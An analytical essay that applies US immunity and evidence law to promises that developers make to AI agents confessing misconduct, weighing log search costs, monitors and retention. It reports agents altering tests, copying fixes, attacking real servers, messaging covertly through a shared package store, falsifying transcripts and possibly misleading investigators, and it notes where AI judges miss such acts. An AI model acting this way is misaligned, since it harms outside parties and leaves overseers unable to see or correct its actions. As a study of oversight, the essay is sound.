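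The suggestion mattered because a general search for misconduct would not have flagged the six runs as unusual. Breaking into a server is the assigned task in a hacking exercise, but in these six runs the servers were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but then talked itself out of the idea that it was. Those sentences went unread for up to three months. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs as they came in would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

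The disclosure also gave Anthropic a reason to search, an effect that counting logs doesn't measure. The company already had the technical means to run the same search in May.

The review is a limited measure of how well such searches work. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many relevant runs it may have missed, so six is a minimum. If there had been twelve, the company would have found only half of them, and someone reading logs at random would have reached one after about 10,800 logs. The review also covered only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, so a relevant run mistakenly left off the list of those runs would not have been searched.

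### What to look for and where it lies

A searcher can learn from a pointer what to look for or where it is, and software is making the location much cheaper to find. Suppose the developer in the running example already suspects its agents of altering tests. It lists the 20,000 runs that changed a test file and has a model judge read only those, for about $2,900 at the GPT-5 price above. If the judge does as well as the best one in Zhong and colleagues' test, it flags about 1,000 clean runs and has an 86% chance of flagging the run of 12 May. If that run is flagged, the engineer reaches it after reading about 500 logs, which takes 42 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because a judge is likely to raise more false alarms among runs that all touch test files than among runs in general. But a company could still easily afford the search. For this developer, an identifier saves a few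 thousand dollars and perhaps a few weeks of someone's time.

A developer can cheaply run an AI judge over a million logs and still miss misconduct that the judge treats as routine, as Opus 4.6 did with the copied fixes. A judge could likewise miss the agent in Lee and colleagues' example that kept preferring expensive flights. In these cases, a confession that describes the misconduct without locating it can be more useful than a run's identifier. If an agent admits that it has been copying fixes out of a project's history, the developer can search all the logs for the command it used in an afternoon.

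Such a search would return every run in which any agent had done the same thing, including runs by agents that did not confess. A description therefore leads to more logs than an identifier does. But an identifier can also provide a description, because once the engineer has seen how the agent altered the test on 12 May, she can look for the same trick elsewhere. A developer that has promised not to use what a confession leads to may find that one sentence in it has led to hundreds of logs.

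A more detailed description can also make the search worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating, taken from what Hodoscope had found, to their judges' instructions. The share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%, but the strongest judge's share fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the strongest judge focus on particular tricks at the expense of its own broader reasoning. Similarly, a developer that tunes its monitoring to the misconduct its agents have confessed could become worse at noticing other misconduct.

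### The METR and Redwood investigation

Finding the right logs can be easier than understanding them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand what the agents had done and why.

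OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged messages by creating directories in a shared store of software packages, with names that began with "zz". To find these agents' transcripts for the investigators, OpenAI searched for the name of the storage location followed by "zz", which returned 1,196 transcripts.

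METR tested how complete its dataset was by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. So one text search was mostly enough to identify which transcripts to read, but it required knowing that the agents talked to one another on the board. An earlier search for signs of the intrusion itself had found only about 285 transcripts.

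Understanding the transcripts was much harder. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 and estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That averages about $300 a transcript, but the total covers all their experiments and repeated analyses rather than a single reading of each transcript. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read three million tokens.

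They therefore had to rely on AI agents to do most of the reading, and METR reports that these agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, the reading agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model it used, which had itself taken part in the attack, was sometimes misleading them. METR thinks a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no human team could have covered the material in the time available.

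Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, partly because the computing environments had reset during the runs. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. Agents had falsified parts of some transcripts.

The five-minute log in the running example is too short to show any of this. If a log runs to several million tokens, an agent that names the run tells the engineer where to start reading but still leaves her with weeks of work or an unreliable AI reader. A report that marks the exact step, as Lee and colleagues' reporting tool does, saves her much more work. The length of individual logs can matter as much as their number, and when agents run for days, a pointer to a place within a log may be the most valuable kind.

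### Alerts that led nowhere and logs that expire

OpenAI had several good pointers to the message board before the attack, none of them a confession. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an early version of the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about systematic probing of the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the package store to exchange messages, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July and another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package store.

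OpenAI took the store offline and tightened its controls, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communications at the time, and that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

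The formulas for how many logs a searcher has to read assume that someone is searching. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew which evaluation was involved and how the agents were communicating, but the matter went no further for another week. The fact that a developer could have found a log, or even had an alert that led straight to it, does not show that the developer would have read the log or seen its importance.

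A search also has to reach a log before the developer deletes it. One engineer reading 96 logs a day would get through about 8,600 between 12 May and 10 August, when the log would be deleted, so she would have less than a 1% chance of reaching it. Meanwhile, the agents would add about 11,000 new logs every day. Under the same 90-day rule, Anthropic would have lost any log from before 24 April by the time it started its review on 23 July, possibly including the log of its earliest incident, which dates from some time in April.

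The deadline applies to pointers too. If the agent in the running example waited until 11 August to confess, the engineer would find nothing, even with the exact identifier. The developer would then have only the confession, which it had promised not to use. Longer retention makes every kind of search more likely to succeed, including searches that don't rely on a confession, but it also leaves more logs to search.

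A confession can also save a log from deletion. When OpenAI took the compromised package store offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage, and a careful developer would probably do the same with any log an agent names. Suppose that on 3 June the engineer marks the 12 May log for preservation but does not open it. In September a customer complains about the faulty code, and a colleague who has never heard of the confession traces the fault to the 12 May run and reads the log. The confession did not guide his search, but the log would have been deleted without it.

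## Leads to documents: Kastigar and Hubbell

Prosecutors, like developers, have reason to offer protection for a confession because searching without one may be hopeless. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Kastigar* that only those who took part in a crime can give useful testimony about many offences. A bribe may be recorded in a ledger, but to find the entry, an investigator has to know that there was a bribe and whose ledger to check. If the person who paid the bribe reveals this under immunity, a court then has to decide whether prosecutors may use the ledger against him.

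### The bargain in Kastigar

A witness in the United States can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate him. Under the federal immunity statute, 18 U.S.C. § 6002, a witness who receives an immunity order has to answer anyway. In exchange, the government gives up using his answers, or any evidence derived from them, against him.

In February 1971 the government called the *Kastigar* witnesses before a federal grand jury (a panel that hears evidence in private and decides whether to bring charges) in California and obtained such an order. They still refused to answer, and a judge held them in contempt and ordered them into custody. They argued that they could be made to testify only if they were given immunity from prosecution for the whole offence. Otherwise, they said, prosecutors could use their answers to find leads and other witnesses, and nobody could trace all the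 subtle ways the answers had hurt them.

The Court had already rejected a weaker promise in *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892). A witness refused to testify under a statute that protected only his own words, and the Court held that he was entitled to refuse because prosecutors could still use his answers "to search out other testimony" against him. Congress responded in 1893 with immunity for the whole offence, which remained the usual federal form until Congress passed the present statute in 1970. A developer that promises only not to use the confession itself in its decisions offers roughly the protection the Court found inadequate in *Counselman*.

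In *Kastigar* the Court upheld the 1970 statute by five votes to two. It reasoned that immunity only has to make up for the loss of the right to stay silent. A witness who stays silent can still be prosecuted on other evidence, so a witness with immunity can be too. The statute "grants neither pardon nor amnesty", but it has to leave both sides in substantially the same position as if the witness had refused to answer. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that anyone who has to testify without full immunity is still a witness against himself.

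Under a promise on *Kastigar*'s terms, the agent in the running example would face the same 1% chance of discovery as if it had stayed silent. The developer could still use the log of 12 May if it turned up in the random sample.

The Court answered the worry about leads by reading the statute very broadly. Prosecutors may not use the testimony as an "investigatory lead", and they may not use "evidence obtained by focusing investigation on a witness" because of what he disclosed. If a witness says which drawer holds the ledger, he has given a lead. If he reveals only that he has something to hide, and the police then go through his affairs until they find the ledger themselves, they have focused on him. The agent that names the run of 12 May gives its developer a lead. Had it admitted only to breaking rules, and had the developer then read every log that this agent produced, the developer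 would have been focusing. (Courts have since split over uses of testimony that shape an investigation without yielding evidence.)

A defendant only has to show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the charges. The prosecution must then prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". It has to show where the evidence came from, not just deny that the testimony tainted it. The Court did not want a witness's rights to depend on the "integrity and good faith" of prosecutors, whereas the agent in the running example can rely only on its developer's good faith.

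### The papers Webster Hubbell produced

*Kastigar* was about spoken answers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) is a closer match for the log because it concerned papers that existed before the witness testified.

In December 1994 Webster Hubbell, a former senior official at the Justice Department, pleaded guilty to mail fraud and tax evasion over his billing at an Arkansas law firm. He also promised to give full information to the Independent Counsel, a prosecutor investigating matters connected with the Whitewater Development Corporation and President Clinton. In 1996 the Independent Counsel learned that Hubbell had received large consulting fees. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Hubbell* (Williams and Wald, 1999), the Independent Counsel wanted to know whether the payments were related to Hubbell's testimony about Whitewater.

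The Independent Counsel did not know what papers Hubbell had, so the subpoena of 31 October 1996 asked for 11 very broad categories of documents. One covered any document relating to any direct or indirect source of money, or anything else of value, that Hubbell, his wife or his children had received since January 1993. Another covered his schedule of activities, including telephone message slips and travel tickets.

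On 19 November Hubbell, then in prison, appeared before a grand jury in Arkansas, claimed his privilege and declined to say whether he had any such papers. The prosecutor then produced an immunity order that a judge had signed five days earlier. Hubbell handed over 13,120 pages, holding back only a few papers that he claimed were confidential between lawyer and client. The prosecutor asked him about each of the 11 categories in turn, and each time Hubbell said he had provided everything.

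When the Independent Counsel issued the subpoena, he had not been investigating Hubbell's taxes, but the papers pointed to unreported income. In April 1998 a different grand jury, in Washington, charged Hubbell with ten counts of tax-related crimes and fraud.

The trial judge dismissed the charges, calling the subpoena "the quintessential fishing expedition". The appeals court sent the case back. Judge Wald, who wrote the part of the opinion on immunity, held that the trial judge should have focused on how much the prosecutors knew, on the day of the subpoena, about whether the papers existed and whether Hubbell had them, rather than on their ignorance of the contents. The Independent Counsel conceded that he could not show enough such knowledge, and the Supreme Court took the case.

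### When handing over papers is testimony

Under *Boyd v. United States* (1886), the leading case for much of the twentieth century, the Fifth Amendment protected the contents of a person's private papers. *Fisher v. United States* (1976) ended that protection. The Court reasoned that if a person wrote something voluntarily, a later order to hand it over does not compel him to write it or to repeat it. Justice O'Connor later wrote in *United States v. Doe* that the Fifth Amendment gives "absolutely no protection for the contents of private papers of any kind".

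The contents of a log would have no better claim to protection, because the agent wrote its reasoning in the course of its work, before anyone asked it to confess. The Court in *Hubbell* added that evidence is not protected merely because a regulation required it, such as a rule that drivers must report accidents. An automatic software log is probably closer to such a report than to a private diary.

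Handing over papers can still be testimony, however. Under the act-of-production doctrine, a person who complies with a subpoena implicitly states that the papers exist, that he has or controls them, and that they are authentic. He makes these statements under compulsion, and they can help convict him regardless of what the papers contain.

*Fisher* also created an exception. After interviews with Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agents, several taxpayers collected their accountants' working papers and gave them to their lawyers. The IRS knew the lawyers had the papers, and the accountants who wrote them could confirm they were genuine. The existence and location of the papers were therefore a "foregone conclusion". Handing them over was not protected testimony, because it added "little or nothing to the sum total of the Government's information".

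In *Hubbell* the government argued that it had used only the contents of papers that nobody had forced Hubbell to create. It said that it had obtained them through a simple physical act, would not tell a jury that he had produced them, and did not even need to put them in evidence. It also argued that the existence of his tax and business records was a foregone conclusion, because any businessman has them.

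The Court rejected all of this by eight votes to one. It agreed that the documents' contents were not themselves protected and that the government would not need to mention the act of production at a trial. But it had no doubt that prosecutors had already made derivative use of that act in getting the indictment. They had needed Hubbell's help both to identify sources of information and to produce them. Because the categories were so broad, he had in effect answered a long list of questions about what documents existed and where. The Court compared this to telling an inquisitor the combination of a wall safe rather than handing over the key to a strongbox, because Hubbell had to use what was in his own mind. His testimony was "the first step in a chain of evidence", and the charges had to be dismissed.

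Every page was older than the testimony, but the Court still treated the government's use of the pages as derived from it. "Derived" here describes how investigators reached a document, not when or why somebody wrote it. Prosecutors can therefore be barred from using a document because of how they got it, even if the document has no protection of its own. Under the date rule, which would allow the use of any record made before the confession, the Independent Counsel could have used all 13,120 pages.

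The protection in *Hubbell* applied even though the charges had little to do with the purpose of the subpoena. The Court acknowledged that the investigation had found something other than what the prosecutors expected. Similarly, the engineer might follow a mistaken pointer to the run of 13 May and find the agent deleting files, something it never confessed to. By the reasoning in *Hubbell*, the promise would cover the deletion too.

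### Prior knowledge in Ponds

*Hubbell* left open the cases that fall between papers the government already knows about and papers it has only guessed at. Rogers (2006) dealt with one such case, *United States v. Ponds*, for the federal appeals court in Washington.

Navron Ponds was a criminal defence lawyer who accepted a Mercedes from a drug dealer's mother as his fee and registered it in his sister's name. When the judge at the dealer's sentencing asked where the car was, Ponds did not say that he had it. Prosecutors in Maryland learned of this in 2000 and began to investigate. Federal agents found the Mercedes at his apartment building. The prosecutors then issued a subpoena with six demands, several about the car or the dealer's fees. They gave Ponds immunity for the act of producing the documents, and he handed over about 300 pages.

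The papers and the grand jury transcripts soon reached prosecutors in Washington. An IRS agent used information first learned in the Maryland grand jury to support applications for search warrants. The searches yielded six boxes of documents. These showed that Ponds had used a tax preparer, whose records gave further details of his finances. A jury convicted him of five counts of tax evasion and two of fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison.

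The appeals court reversed the convictions. It held that the government had to show with "reasonable particularity" that it had known the documents existed and where they were before Ponds produced them, and that it had not shown this for most of them. The phrase came from the same court's 1999 opinion in *Hubbell*. The Supreme Court had not adopted it, but Rogers thought it captured what the justices had cared about. The trial court now had to determine how far the prosecutors had used material they should not have, and whether that use was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

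That could be tricky, because an investigation can mix protected and unprotected steps. The Maryland prosecutors had also applied for Ponds's tax returns, and the IRS replied that he had filed none for 1996 or 1997. They filed the application soon after he produced his papers, but they had prepared it beforehand, so it may not have depended on them. The warrant applications are harder to defend because they used information that came out in the grand jury.

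Rogers explains the rule with a murder weapon. Suppose a suspect under immunity tells a grand jury where the weapon is. The police may not retrieve it for use against him, even if prosecutors never mention how the police found it and connect it to him only through fingerprints or DNA. If the police come across the same weapon during an investigation already under way, prosecutors may use it. The weapon and the fingerprints are the same in both versions and existed before the suspect testified.

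### The case against Hubbell

Some respected judges and lawyers think *Hubbell* was wrongly decided. Judge Williams dissented from the appeals court's ruling on immunity, and Chief Justice Rehnquist adopted Williams's reasons in a one-sentence dissent in the Supreme Court. Waxman, Robinson and colleagues make the fullest argument in *Brief for the United States Department of Justice as Amicus Curiae*, which the department filed in November 1999 as an interested outsider.

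Williams proposed a test under which the government could use whatever it would have learned if the papers had appeared in the grand jury room "unsolicited and unmarked", like manna from heaven. It could read the papers and follow up what they contained, but it could not use the fact that they came from Hubbell or that he had put a particular paper in a particular category. Samuel Alito had suggested much the same test in a 1986 law review article, before he became a judge, imagining papers that materialised as if by magic.

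This test depends on a distinction between two meanings of "existence". When Hubbell complied, he implied that papers matching the subpoena's description existed, and Williams agreed that prosecutors could not use that implication. But anyone can see that the particular sheets of paper on the table exist, so the government needs no testimony to prove it.

Waxman and colleagues add that one act can have a testimonial part and a physical part, and that the law forbids only the use of the testimonial part. They rely on *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990), in which police videotaped a drunk driver answering questions before anyone told him of his right to silence. The Court let prosecutors use his slurred speech but not his answer that he did not know the date of his sixth birthday. On this view, the government got Hubbell's papers because he physically delivered them, and it did not need anything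 he implied by doing so.

They also point to an awkward practical result of the rule the Court later adopted. Prosecutors need immunity for an act of production only when they don't know enough about the papers to call them a foregone conclusion. Under that rule, immunity in those cases makes the contents unusable against the person who produced them. The immunity statute would then do almost nothing for prosecutors who want documents from their suspect, and the rule would in effect restore the old protection for private papers under *Boyd*.

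The argument from physical delivery is the weaker of the two. In *Muniz* the slurring would have been audible whatever the driver answered, but in *Hubbell* nobody could have delivered the right papers without first deciding which ones they were, so the physical act depended on the mental one. Williams's distinction is sound for proof at trial, since the papers did prove their own existence once they were produced. But *Kastigar*'s ban on leads concerns how the government finds evidence, and treating the papers as if they had fallen from heaven ignores the help that Hubbell gave.

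The practical objection is harder to answer, and *Ponds* supports it. Rogers acknowledged that the rule creates "real risks for prosecutors planning on prosecuting those whom they subpoena". Prosecutors have to decide whether the information is worth the risk of losing the case against the person who supplies it. A developer that makes an equally broad promise faces the same choice, and may learn of serious misconduct that it has given up the right to penalise.

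The protection is personal, which partly limits the loss. The Supreme Court noted that Hubbell's privilege would not have affected the charges against three other people named in the same indictment. If the log of 12 May also shows a second agent approving the altered test, a promise on these terms leaves the developer free to act against that agent. This works well enough if the two agents are different models, but if they are copies of the same model, retraining the second agent for what the log shows would also change the one that confessed.

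Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, voted with the majority but thought the law might protect too little. He collected eighteenth-century evidence that a "witness" once meant anyone who furnished evidence of any kind. On that reading, the government could not have compelled Hubbell to hand over incriminating papers without immunity, even if it already knew about them.

### Whether an unread log is a foregone conclusion

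The Justice Department's main argument would not help the developer in the running example, because it depends on Hubbell having physically delivered something. The agent only names a run, and the engineer fetches the log herself. Waxman and colleagues accept that immunity prevents the government from using the testimonial side of an act as an investigatory lead, and the agent's confession is entirely testimonial, like the suspect's answer about where the weapon is. In this respect, protecting the log is easier to justify than protecting Hubbell's papers was.

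The developer has a better argument from possession. Hubbell held the papers and the prosecutors did not even know that they existed. The developer already holds the log. It knows that every run leaves one, it has an identifier and a storage address for each, and if no agent can write to the log store it knows that they are authentic. Everything that a person communicates by producing a document was known to the developer before the agent confessed. It could show the existence and location of each of its 1,000,000 logs with far more than reasonable particularity. (Courts have ruled separately on records that investigators held before a witness testified.)

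It may not matter that nobody had read the log. The appeals court in *Hubbell* expressly held that the government's ignorance of the documents' contents was the wrong thing to consider. In *Fisher*, the IRS had presumably not read the accountants' working papers either, since it needed a summons to get them. So a developer might argue that the log of 12 May is fully a foregone conclusion, because nobody has to hand anything over.

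I think this argument fails — but that is a matter of what the exception measures.

 

The foregone-conclusion exception depends on how much a statement adds to what the investigator already knows. The taxpayers in *Fisher* stated, in effect, that certain papers existed and that they had access to them, which the IRS already knew. The agent stated that the log of 12 May shows it altering a test. The developer knew that the log existed but did not know that it differed from the other 999,999, and the confession supplied the 19.9 bits needed to pick it out.

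The IRS also knew which papers it wanted before anyone surrendered them. Its agents were already investigating those taxpayers and wanted the working papers for particular years. They had not read the papers, but they did not need the taxpayers to tell them which ones to read. For a developer, the equivalent question is whether it had singled out the log before the AI confessed.

| The developer's position on 2 June | What the confession adds | Is the log a foregone conclusion? |
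|---|---|---|
| It holds a log for every run, nearly all unread | Which log to open, and a reason to open it | No |
| It has a list of 20,000 runs that changed a test file, but no plan to read them | Which of the 20,000 to open, and a reason to open it | No |
| It is reading 200 suspicious runs in order, and the run of 12 May is among them | An earlier place in the queue | Largely |
| It has traced a customer's complaint to the run of 12 May and is about to open the log | The agent's own account of the edit | Yes |

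The developer in the second row has the information it needs to narrow the search but has not used it. The government had a similar problem in *Hubbell* when it argued that every businessman keeps tax records. The U.S. Supreme Court called that argument overbroad, because a true statement about a whole category did not show that prosecutors knew of the papers they eventually got. The developer's knowledge is much better, since it knows where each log is, but it lacked a reason to read this one.

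Automated monitoring complicates the idea of an unread log. Suppose a model judge had processed the whole log of 12 May and given it a suspicion score of 0.3, when staff look only at scores above 0.8. The developer's database would then have held a number reflecting the contents of a log that no person had read. *Fisher*, *Hubbell* and *Ponds* involved nothing like this. It seems best to ask whether the score would have led anyone to open the log. At 0.3 it would not have, so the developer would still have found the log through the confession. At 0.9 the log would already have been in the queue for staff to review, and the developer would have lost nothing by promising not to use what the confession led to.

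A developer therefore has some control over how much evidence such a promise stops it from using. If it searches its logs for altered tests and lists the runs it means to read before it asks its agents to confess, it can keep using those logs whatever the agents then say. But the list would not include runs for misconduct that nobody had thought to describe, so the promise would cover any evidence of it that a confession led to.

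## What prompted the search: Murray v. United States

Before asking for confessions, a developer can list the logs it means to read. The list can show what the developer already knew, but not why somebody later opened a particular log. An engineer with a list of 200 suspicious runs might hear the confession and go straight to the run of 12 May. *Murray v. United States* (1988) raised a similar problem. Federal agents had good grounds to search a building, broke into it without a warrant, and came back later with one.

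### Two entries into a warehouse

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, agents acting on informants' tips were watching Michael Murray, James Carter and several others on 6 April 1983. At about 1:45 p.m. they saw Murray drive a truck and Carter drive a camper into a warehouse in South Boston. When the two drove out about 20 minutes later, the agents could see a tractor-trailer inside with a long, dark container on it. Murray and Carter handed their vehicles over to other drivers, and agents followed and arrested those drivers. Both vehicles contained marijuana.

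Several agents then went to the warehouse, and when nobody answered, a supervisor forced the door with a tire iron. They found no one inside but saw a large number of bales wrapped in burlap. They left without touching the bales, kept watch on the building and applied for a warrant. Their application did not mention the entry or anything they had seen inside. A magistrate granted the warrant at 10:40 p.m. The agents immediately went back in and seized 270 bales of marijuana and notebooks listing the customers.

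The trial judge let prosecutors use all of this, and Murray and Carter were convicted of conspiracy. The appeals court assumed that the first entry was unlawful but said it was "absolutely certain" that the entry had contributed nothing to the warrant.

The bales were in the warehouse before the agents broke in, and the break-in did not change them, just as the confession of 3 June did not change the log of 12 May. This did not help the government, because nearly everything the police seize existed before they seized it, and a rule that excused a search on that ground would leave almost nothing to exclude. The Court considered whether physical objects need their own rule, because another case had suggested that police who seize an object illegally cannot later seize it lawfully unless they return it first. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, dismissed this as "metaphysical analysis".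 He applied the same rule to objects and knowledge, and it depended on how the agents obtained them the second time.

### The independent source

The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officials unlawfully seized a company's papers, copied them, and used what they learned to frame a new indictment. When a judge ordered them to return the originals, they served subpoenas for the same papers. The government argued that the Constitution protected the company's physical possession of the papers but didn't stop the government from using what it had learned by reading them. A developer would make much the same argument if it read a confession and then filed a routine request for the log.

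Justice Holmes replied that this would only make the government take two steps instead of one. Evidence that officials acquire in a forbidden way, he wrote, "shall not be used at all". But the facts do not become "sacred and inaccessible", and the government may prove them if it also learns them from an independent source. (The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protected the company as well as its officers, although companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege.)

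Murray and Carter wanted to limit this exception to evidence that police first find in a lawful search. That would have covered the customers' notebooks, if the agents had missed them on the first visit, but not the bales. The majority rejected this limit and held that police may use a fact they learned unlawfully if they learn it again in a way that doesn't depend on the first. Applied to logs, this rule would let a developer who opened a log because of a confession use it after someone else found it independently.

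### The two questions and the dissent

The second search of the warehouse had to be "genuinely independent" of the first. The U.S. Supreme Court asked two questions to find out:

- Did what the agents saw during the unlawful entry prompt their decision to seek a warrant?
- Did they give the magistrate information from that entry, and did it affect his decision?

The agents had not told the magistrate about the entry, so it did not affect his decision to issue the warrant. But the trial judge had never found that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had not gone in. He had found that they entered partly to stop anyone destroying evidence, which suggests that they already planned to collect it under a warrant. The majority thought this inference too weak, and the Court voted four to three to send the case back for a finding on what the agents would have done.

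Justice Marshall, dissenting with Justices Stevens and O'Connor, thought the ruling would encourage police to break in first. Getting a warrant takes time, so they could look inside and apply for one only if they found drugs, without mentioning the entry. Scalia answered that an officer with enough evidence for a warrant would be foolish to do this, because he would then have to convince a trial court that the entry had influenced neither him nor the magistrate. Marshall was not reassured, since officers write the application and are usually the only witnesses to their own intentions. The FBI supervisor in this case had testified that the agents had not discussed a warrant before they went in.

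Marshall wanted proof that a judge could check, such as a warrant application already under way. The majority declined to require it, but said courts should not accept officers' assurances when the facts make them implausible.

A developer could do what Marshall feared without anyone lying outright. It could ask its agents for confessions, use them to learn which parts of the log store were worth searching, and then order an "audit" of those parts.

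The justices also disagreed about which hypothetical to compare with the real case. Marshall asked whether the agents would have returned with a warrant if they had broken in and found the warehouse empty. Scalia thought this irrelevant. He compared the real case with one in which there was no break-in, and asked whether the break-in had "any effect in producing the warrant". Scalia's reasoning is sounder as an account of what caused the warrant, but Marshall's question is useful for confessions. Suppose a developer audits an agent's runs every time it asks for a confession, whatever the agent answers. The request leads to the audit, so an agent that admits misconduct is no more likely to be audited than one that denies it. If the developer would instead have cancelled the audit after a denial, the audit went ahead because the agent confessed.

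### How later courts decide what prompted a search

In *United States v. Restrepo* (1992), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, officers were investigating three houses in Houston. They entered one for a "security sweep" although the woman at the door had refused to let them search. They found Luis Pulido in an upstairs bathroom and kept the occupants in the living room for four hours while a customs officer obtained warrants for all three houses. Unlike the agents in *Murray*, the customs officer described the sweep in his application.

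The trial judge excluded the evidence because the government had not shown that the magistrate disregarded the sweep. The appeals court thought this standard was too demanding. It told judges to strike out the tainted facts and ask whether the remaining facts would justify a warrant, which in this case they would. What had prompted the officers to seek the warrant was a separate question that depended on their actual motives. Since people rarely record their motives, a judge would usually have to infer them from the circumstances. The court suggested looking at what the sweep had revealed, how much this added to what the officers already knew, and the fact that they had sought warrants for the two other houses at the same time.

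The warrants for the other houses work a little like a control group. The opinion mentions no sweep of either house, so those applications are good evidence of what the officers would have done about Pulido's house without a sweep. A developer could make a similar comparison by checking whether it also opened the logs of similar agents that had not confessed.

Other federal appeals courts treat the magistrate's decision as *Restrepo* does. The Department of Justice's *Thompson, Jenkins v. United States*, a brief opposing an appeal to the Supreme Court, cites several of them. In that case an officer had unlawfully squeezed bags in a hotel room and felt brick-shaped objects inside, and a colleague mentioned this to the magistrate. The evidence was still admissible because the written application was strong enough without the remark. This approach makes it fairly easy to show that tainted information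 did not affect a magistrate, so more depends on what prompted the police to apply.

The Georgia Supreme Court unanimously held in *Tatum v. The State* in June 2024 that courts must answer that question. A deputy had watched a video on a man's phone without a warrant, and the later warrant application described the video. The lower court had asked only whether the other facts in the application were sufficient. The higher court said a judge must also decide whether the State would have sought the warrant if the deputy had never watched the video. If the State would not have sought it, prosecutors cannot rely on the independent-source exception.

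Police can often meet this test if they had specific information before the search. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Bell* (2019), an officer opened a suspect's flip phone, probably unlawfully, and saw a photograph of a gun. But an informant had already told officers that the suspect had texted him a picture of a stolen AK-47. According to FEDagent's *Inclusion of Illegally Obtained Evidence Does Not Defeat Detailed Warrant Application*, the court found it "hard to believe" that the agent on the case would not have sought a warrant anyway. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Colorado v. Thompson*, the State lost the argument because it had offered too little evidence of an independent source.

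The Alameda County District Attorney's Office advises prosecutors that they have strong evidence if an officer was already writing the warrant application, or was on his way to the station to write it, when the illegality happened. Courts do not require this, and may also consider how serious the crime was and whether any reasonable officer would have applied.

### Asking the same questions about a log

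Suppose the developer's logs contain customers' code, and an engineer needs a data officer's approval to open one. Under *Murray*, we would ask whether the confession prompted the engineer to request the log, and whether it affected the officer's decision to approve the request.

The question about approval is useful only if the data officer applies a real standard. A magistrate has to find probable cause, so a court can remove the tainted facts and check whether the rest still meets that standard. If the developer lets its staff open any log for any work-related reason, practically every request would succeed without the confession, so whether the logs count as independent evidence would depend on what prompted the engineer to search them.

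In an automated audit, it is unclear whose motive counts. Marshall raised the same problem about police officers, whose intentions may differ from their supervisors'. A program that draws 1% of logs at random has no intentions, but somebody chose the sample size and the dates it covers. It seems best to examine the motives of everyone who could have changed those settings after hearing the confession.

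**The engineer opens the log because of the confession.** This is what happens in the example, and the search is not independent. The engineer could give the run's change to a test file as her stated reason for requesting the log and omit the confession, as the agents in *Murray* omitted the bales. This would keep the confession from influencing the data officer, but it wouldn't change why the engineer asked. Nor could the developer plausibly claim that it would have asked for this log anyway. On 2 June it knew only that 20,000 runs had changed a test file, whereas the agent in *Bell* already knew about a particular photograph.

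On 4 June, a scheduled audit randomly samples the run of 12 May, and the log goes to a reviewer who doesn't know about the confession. Her search is independent even if the engineer opened the same log the day before. Marshall would presumably have agreed, since he thought the clearest case for the exception was a separate investigation shielded from the tainted information.

What the reviewer knew, and when, can decide whether the logs count as independent evidence. In the Third Circuit's *United States v. Irvin* (2026), officers entered an apartment without a warrant and saw a gun. A detective who arrived later saw it from the doorway within 10 to 15 seconds, before anyone told him it was there. The trial judge believed him, so the warrant based on his observation stood. If everyone already on a case knows too much, an organisation can bring in someone new. The Georgia Supreme Court described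 an earlier case in which, after a judge invalidated a warrant, the State gave a redacted file to a new investigator, who lawfully obtained similar evidence.

An audit can also begin independently and then rely on the confession to finish. In a Colorado Court of Appeals case, police had a second warrant to search a phone, and that warrant would have counted as independent. But they unlocked the phone with a PIN code they had obtained illegally, and the court held that the trial judge should have excluded the evidence. Similarly, if the sampled log were several million tokens long, the reviewer might use the confession to find the step where the agent altered the test. Her discovery of the edit would then depend on the confession, even though the audit had led her to the log.

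**The developer moves a planned audit forward.** Suppose the developer had already scheduled a 1 July audit of every run that changed a test file. After the confession, it holds the audit on 5 June instead and finds the edit. By the test in *Tatum*, the confession did not prompt the audit, because the developer would have carried it out anyway. But the confession did make the audit happen earlier. The developer is really claiming that the 1 July audit would have found the edit too, which is an argument from inevitable discovery.

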